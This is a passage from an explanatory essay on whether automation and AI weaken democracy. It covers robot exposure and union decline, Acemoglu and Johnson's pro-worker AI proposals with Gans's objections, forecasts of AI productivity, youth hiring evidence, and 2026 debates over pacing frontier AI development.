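A vote for a populist party does not by itself harm democracy. In a democracy, people who lose from economic change are supposed to be able to vote against the government, which most English weavers could not do in 1811. Trump won a competitive election in 2016, and the studies of robots and votes help to explain how he came to office. They do not explain his conduct in office, including his attempt to overturn his defeat in 2020, which was a direct attack on a competitive election.

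The second step of the argument requires evidence that automation weakened elections, courts or other limits on rulers. Studies that compare districts or voters within a country can hardly provide it, and comparisons between countries do not support automation as the main cause of such weakening. Levinson names Turkey and India among the countries whose leaders openly disrespect democratic institutions, and both use far fewer robots per worker than Germany or Sweden.

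Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Dissatisfaction can make people less willing to defend democratic institutions, but it can also lead them to demand reform, as it did in Britain in 1831.

The clearest institutional effect is on unions. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) estimated union membership by region and industry in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. They used surveys to calculate how likely each type of person was to belong to a union, then weighted those likelihoods by the number of people of each type in the census. In regions where exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, membership fell by about a third of a standard deviation.

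Robots reduced union membership by shifting employment from heavily unionised factories to services, where few workers join. They did not clearly reduce membership within the industries that adopted them. Acemoglu counts unions as part of democracy, so by his definition robots have weakened a democratic institution in western Europe. Boix's narrower definition leaves unions out, so their decline does not count as a weakening of democracy. Even so, workers have lost an organisation that connected them to the parties of the left and helped to direct their anger towards pay and jobs.

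## Artificial intelligence as the newest case

Robots and older software mostly took over routine work, because a programmer had to specify every step in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) learns from examples of what people do, so it can also take over tasks that nobody could reduce to exact rules, such as drafting a contract or dealing with an unusual complaint. Many graduates do work that earlier machines could not, and they now have reason to worry too.

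Acemoglu and Johnson think AI can either replace workers or assist them, and that governments should encourage firms to build tools that assist. A more pessimistic argument is that democracy spread because rulers needed ordinary people to work and fight, and that it will lose this foundation if machines can do both.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and Johnson compare AI with the textile machines of Ricardo's time. They think it may raise average productivity while replacing many workers and making the remaining jobs worse. They worry partly about monitoring. An employer who cannot see how hard people work may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, to give them a job worth keeping. If software records everything workers do, the employer loses that reason to pay well.

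They call the alternative "pro-worker AI". *Building pro-Worker AI*, a 2026 paper they wrote with David Autor for the Hamilton Project, defines it as technology that makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". The economist Joshua Gans quotes this definition in *WTF is pro-worker AI* and notes that the only technology they consider clearly good for workers is the kind that creates new tasks. Their example is the wiring of modern buildings, where fibre-optic cables, computer networks and heating that responds to people's presence gave electricians complex new work.

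The three economists proposed a set of policies in 2023 and extended it in 2026. The table combines Gans's list of these policies with the list in a Project Syndicate column that Dhaka Courier republished.

| Measure | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Tax labour and equipment or algorithms equally | Firms could no longer save tax by replacing a person with software |
| Limit workplace surveillance | Employers would gain less from AI that watches staff |
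| Give workers a stronger voice | Staff could influence how their employer uses AI |
| Fund technology that complements people | Inventors could afford to develop tools that firms would not pay for |
| Build AI expertise in government | Officials could judge systems before buying or regulating them |
| Steer adoption in schools and health care | Large public buyers would create demand for tools that help teachers and nurses |
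| Enforce competition law (added in 2026) | A few companies would have less control over what gets built |
| Protect workers' expertise as intellectual property (added in 2026) | Companies could not freely train AI on skills that workers had developed |
| Relax occupational licensing (added in 2026) | People using AI could do work now reserved for licensed professions |

The tax measure mainly discourages so-so automation. Suppose an employee costs a firm $50,000 in pay and $10,000 in taxes, and untaxed software could do the same job for $55,000. The firm saves $5,000 by automating, although the software costs $5,000 more than the employee's pay. Society gains nothing from the change, and the government loses $10,000 in revenue. With equal taxes, the firm would keep the employee, but it would still automate if the software cost $20,000.

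History gives some support to the idea that public money can steer technology. Congress paid for research that helped machines harvest cotton, and the Air Force paid for machine tools that took control away from machinists. Both efforts succeeded, but both promoted automation. Whether a government would use the same powers for workers depends on who influences it. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* defends Acemoglu but calls his proposals "all too vague".

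### Can anyone tell in advance?

Gans doubts that anyone can reliably identify pro-worker technology before people use it. He sees a contradiction in the definition. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce.

Suppose 100 specialists earn $100 a day, and 300 less-trained people earn $40. An AI tool then lets all 400 do the specialists' work, and competition brings everyone's pay to $60. Total daily pay rises from $22,000 to $24,000. Each less-trained worker gains $20 a day, but each specialist loses $40. Gans points out that schools have the same effect. Mass literacy reduced the advantage of the few who could already read, and hardly anyone considers it harmful to workers.

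The 2026 paper gives a teaching aid as an example of pro-worker AI, because it could help teachers attend to each pupil and might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans likes the idea but replies that it might also allow less-qualified people to teach, which would put the aid in a different category.

The history of earlier machines mostly supports him, since the cotton gin helped slavery spread and spinning machines at first enriched handloom weavers. Still, some effects were easy to foresee. A labourer who threshed by hand in winter could tell that a threshing machine would reduce his income.

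Several of the proposed measures also require no forecast. A government can equalise taxes or restrict surveillance without knowing which inventions will follow. The objection is much stronger against subsidies, because an official has to decide which tools to fund.

Gans would prefer to start with market failures, harms such as pollution that a firm causes to others without paying for them. A defender of Acemoglu could answer that damage to democracy is such a harm, since a company that dismisses its staff saves their wages but pays nothing for the political consequences. But a government would have to know the size of the damage to set a tax on it, and the studies of robots and voting give only rough estimates of lost votes and none of harm to courts or elections.

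### A forecast of small gains

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.53 per cent over ten years. That is about 0.05 per cent a year. The forecast uses a simple rule:

productivity gain = share of the economy's costs in the tasks AI takes over × average saving on those tasks

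If AI takes over tasks that make up 5 per cent of costs and makes them 10 per cent cheaper, the gain is 0.5 per cent. If it takes over 20 per cent and halves their cost, the gain is 10 per cent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on judgements about what AI can do and how many firms will use it.

The ten years end in 2034, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right. But AI can already do much more than it could in 2024. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations, for an average of under $3 each. A typical one would take a leading expert up to about a day, so the saving on work like this is nearly total. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, Acemoglu has conceded that he missed "agentic AI", systems that carry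 out long series of steps on their own.

AI's economic effect depends as much on how many firms use it as on its ability, and a physics calculation by itself adds almost nothing to national income. Acemoglu praised AI's mathematical proofs in an August 2026 interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg, *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026), and said that only someone with their head in the sand could call current models "stochastic parrots". But he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and said that employment in customer service had hardly changed.

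When *Power and Progress* came out, Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* challenged the expectation of small gains from AI. He argued that firms reorganise around AI only where the benefit is large, because doing so is difficult. He cited programmers whose productivity rose by as much as half. He also doubted that firms would rush to discard staff whose experience they needed, since hospitals had kept hiring radiologists years after AI experts advised against training more.

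Smith also objects that Acemoglu's 2026 study of birth rates implies that automation can make up for a shortage of young workers, but a technology that hardly raised productivity could not do so.

Even if the gains are larger than Acemoglu forecasts, workers' wages could still fall. The table uses the earlier simple task model, with its starting wage of 60, to show how much output would have to grow to keep the wage at that level as machines took over more tasks.

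| Labour share | Output per worker needed for a wage of 60 | Income of capital owners, per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (before AI) | 100 | 40 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 140 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 940 |
| 0% | No amount is enough | All of it |

In the fourth row, workers are exactly as well off as before, but capital owners' income per worker has risen from two-thirds of the wage to almost 16 times the wage. If money buys political influence, workers could lose most of their influence without becoming poorer. If capital were plentiful, workers would get more of the gain, but only while production still needs people.

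### Young people's jobs

Evidence from 2026 shows no general collapse of employment. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

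Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affected the whole labour market. One possible cause is interest rates, which rose sharply in many countries from 2022, as chatbots were becoming popular.

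The American and French results fit a pattern in which employers keep their existing staff and recruit fewer beginners. Dauth and his co-authors found something similar when robots spread through German factories. This slowdown in hiring is easy to miss in total employment figures because nobody loses a job. It could also do lasting damage if people need junior posts to learn the skills for senior ones.

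These findings only partly support the first step of the argument. They concern jobs rather than pay or bargaining power, and cover only the few years since AI chatbots came into wide use. They also include nothing about politics. The workers affected may react differently from the car workers whom robots replaced, since many are younger and better educated.

### The Economist and Acemoglu

Acemoglu's views on AI became part of a public quarrel on 17 August 2026, when The Economist published an article headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". The article credited him with exceptional output but questioned his reputation. It disputed the data behind his 2001 research on colonial institutions, called his idea of an institution too broad, and criticised his forecast for AI. According to Ozturk's *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, the article treated pro-worker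 AI as attractive but self-evident.

The Economist's main complaint about *Power and Progress* was that the book plays down "a much more compelling claim", that technological progress in itself has made the average person many times richer. The economics blogger Maia Mindel quotes this complaint in *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*. McCloskey had made much the same objection, and Acemoglu and Johnson can answer both by saying that they do not dispute the long-run gain.

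Acemoglu wrote on X that the article "feels like a hit piece", and The Economist then printed a letter from him. His central remark, as Yıldız (2026) reports in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, was that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, it was the magazine's criticism that was unconvincing. Acemoglu also defended the colonial data, saying that his best-known critic, David Albouy, had left out half the original sample, including the United States, Canada and Australia.

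Some of Acemoglu's defenders thought The Economist's criticism was really aimed at his influence on AI policy. The column in Dhaka Courier notes that the chief executive of the magazine's largest shareholder has sat on the board of Meta, a leading AI company, since 2025. It does not claim that the magazine takes instructions from AI firms. In any case, a critic's motives do not show whether the criticism is right.

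Much of the dispute has no bearing on automation. Unreliable figures for deaths among colonial settlers, for example, would weaken a theory of why some countries are rich, but not an argument about robots or handlooms. The criticism of the forecast is more relevant, and Acemoglu has partly conceded it.

### Invention without democracy

Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that lasting prosperity needs inclusive institutions, which protect property, encourage innovation and let most people take part in economic and political life. Extractive institutions serve a small elite, which tends to block inventions that threaten it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama objected that China had grown extremely fast under institutions that look extractive.

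Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a dictatorship can grow fast by moving workers from farms to factories and copying foreign technology, as the Soviet Union did, but will struggle once it has to invent for itself. China is harder to explain because it now produces new technology in AI, green energy and electronics while becoming more authoritarian. Ozturk calls China an unresolved test of the argument, while Mindel replies that the Soviet Union also led the United States in space for a time but collapsed within a few decades.

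The Soviet example is a good reason not to judge too early. But if every Chinese success counts as temporary, no success could count against the theory. Its defenders would need to say in advance how long an authoritarian country would have to remain at the technological frontier before they accepted that the theory was wrong.

Together with the rise in Chinese garment workers' pay, this means that an authoritarian country has both innovated and raised wages. Democracy may still make either outcome more likely or more secure, but the Chinese case counts against any claim that democracy is necessary for either.

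### If rulers need neither workers nor soldiers

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that liberal democracy could not survive if 50, 60 or 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable. The pessimistic argument goes further, and reaches its conclusion by asking why rulers ever shared power:

1. For most of the past five thousand years, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the last two centuries, alongside industry.
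2. Industrial states needed large numbers of workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People could therefore put pressure on rulers by striking, refusing to serve or rebelling in crowded cities.
3. Democracy also became less frightening to the rich. A factory is harder to divide up than an estate, and publicly funded schools gave its owner better workers.
4. If machines did all the work and fighting, a strike would stop nothing, and rulers could put down a revolt without relying on soldiers who might refuse orders. Most people would live on public payments, so the rich would see redistribution as a pure loss.

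In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, the elite's decision to extend the vote depends heavily on the cost of repression. In the earlier numerical example, giving labourers the vote costs the elite £60 per labourer. The elite grants the vote if putting down a revolt with troops costs £80 per labourer, but refuses if automated surveillance and weapons reduce that cost to £20.

von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion in a review of theories of democracy and identifies two routes to its decline. One is economic, as inequality grows and elites stop needing an educated workforce. The other is military, because armies of machines need no mass recruitment and make revolts easier to suppress. AI might also remove a traditional weakness of dictatorships. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy from the centre, whereas an AI system might.

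States that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison, because their governments can raise money while relying little on their citizens. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf states stayed authoritarian as they grew rich, and cites research finding that oil economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. Oil states also show that rulers might still provide for people they do not need, in order to stay popular, so citizens could be comfortable but have no say in government.

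The inference depends on its account of why people gained the vote. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and gives more weight to war and the need for educated workers. Automation would weaken those causes too. It would have less effect on the causes that explain much of the British case, such as voters' demand for public services and the party rivalry behind Disraeli's widening of the franchise in 1867.

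Being needed has not always protected people either. Southern planters depended on Black workers, yet southern states took away those workers' votes, partly because planters wanted to keep labour cheap. Being useful gives workers power only if they can withhold their work. The long rule of dictators before 1800 is also weak evidence about the future, because industry, mass schooling and modern democracy are so recent that there are few cases in which their effects can be separated.

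#### Can democracy outlast its causes?

Even if rulers shared power because they needed people, democracy may outlast that need. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took away the vote afterwards. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. Once everyone can vote, parties compete for votes and courts protect the right to cast them, so a politician who tried to abolish elections would face organised opponents.

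These examples are encouraging, but full automation would be a more extreme change. Britain without conscription still needed workers, and most Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes. Established rights can also disappear, as they did in the American South after Reconstruction and in Germany in 1933. Von Knebel cites a study in which only a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a slide towards autocracy had begun.

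The outcome could depend on timing. Voters who still had jobs, and whose army and police were still made up of people, could tax the owners of machines or take a public share in them, but this would be much harder once they had lost that leverage. The technology might also spread widely. Von Knebel mentions predictions that groups outside government will be able to get fully autonomous weapons, which would make revolt possible again, though with terrible consequences.

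### Who sets the pace?

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began asking for limits on its speed. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

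The letter looks a little like the worker voice that Acemoglu and Johnson want. Employees with scarce skills used their position to influence what their employers build, and they appealed to an elected government. But they are a small, well-paid group, and nobody chose them to speak for telephone agents or junior programmers. Their demand also concerned safety more than jobs. Slower development would give governments and workers time to adapt, but it would not change whether the systems replace people or assist them.

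No law required Anthropic's delay, which shows how much of the decision private companies still control. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That control fits Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that powerful people choose the path of technology according to their own vision, even when they mean to serve everyone. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) quotes Acemoglu asking "Which humans? Whose objectives?" of those who want AI to follow human objectives.

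The laws Amodei proposed would move some of these decisions to government, bringing them closer to democratic control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Both could be true, since leading firms can sincerely want regulation and also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Much would depend on whether legislators could write such a law against the companies' wishes, and whether voters could remove legislators who wrote a bad one.
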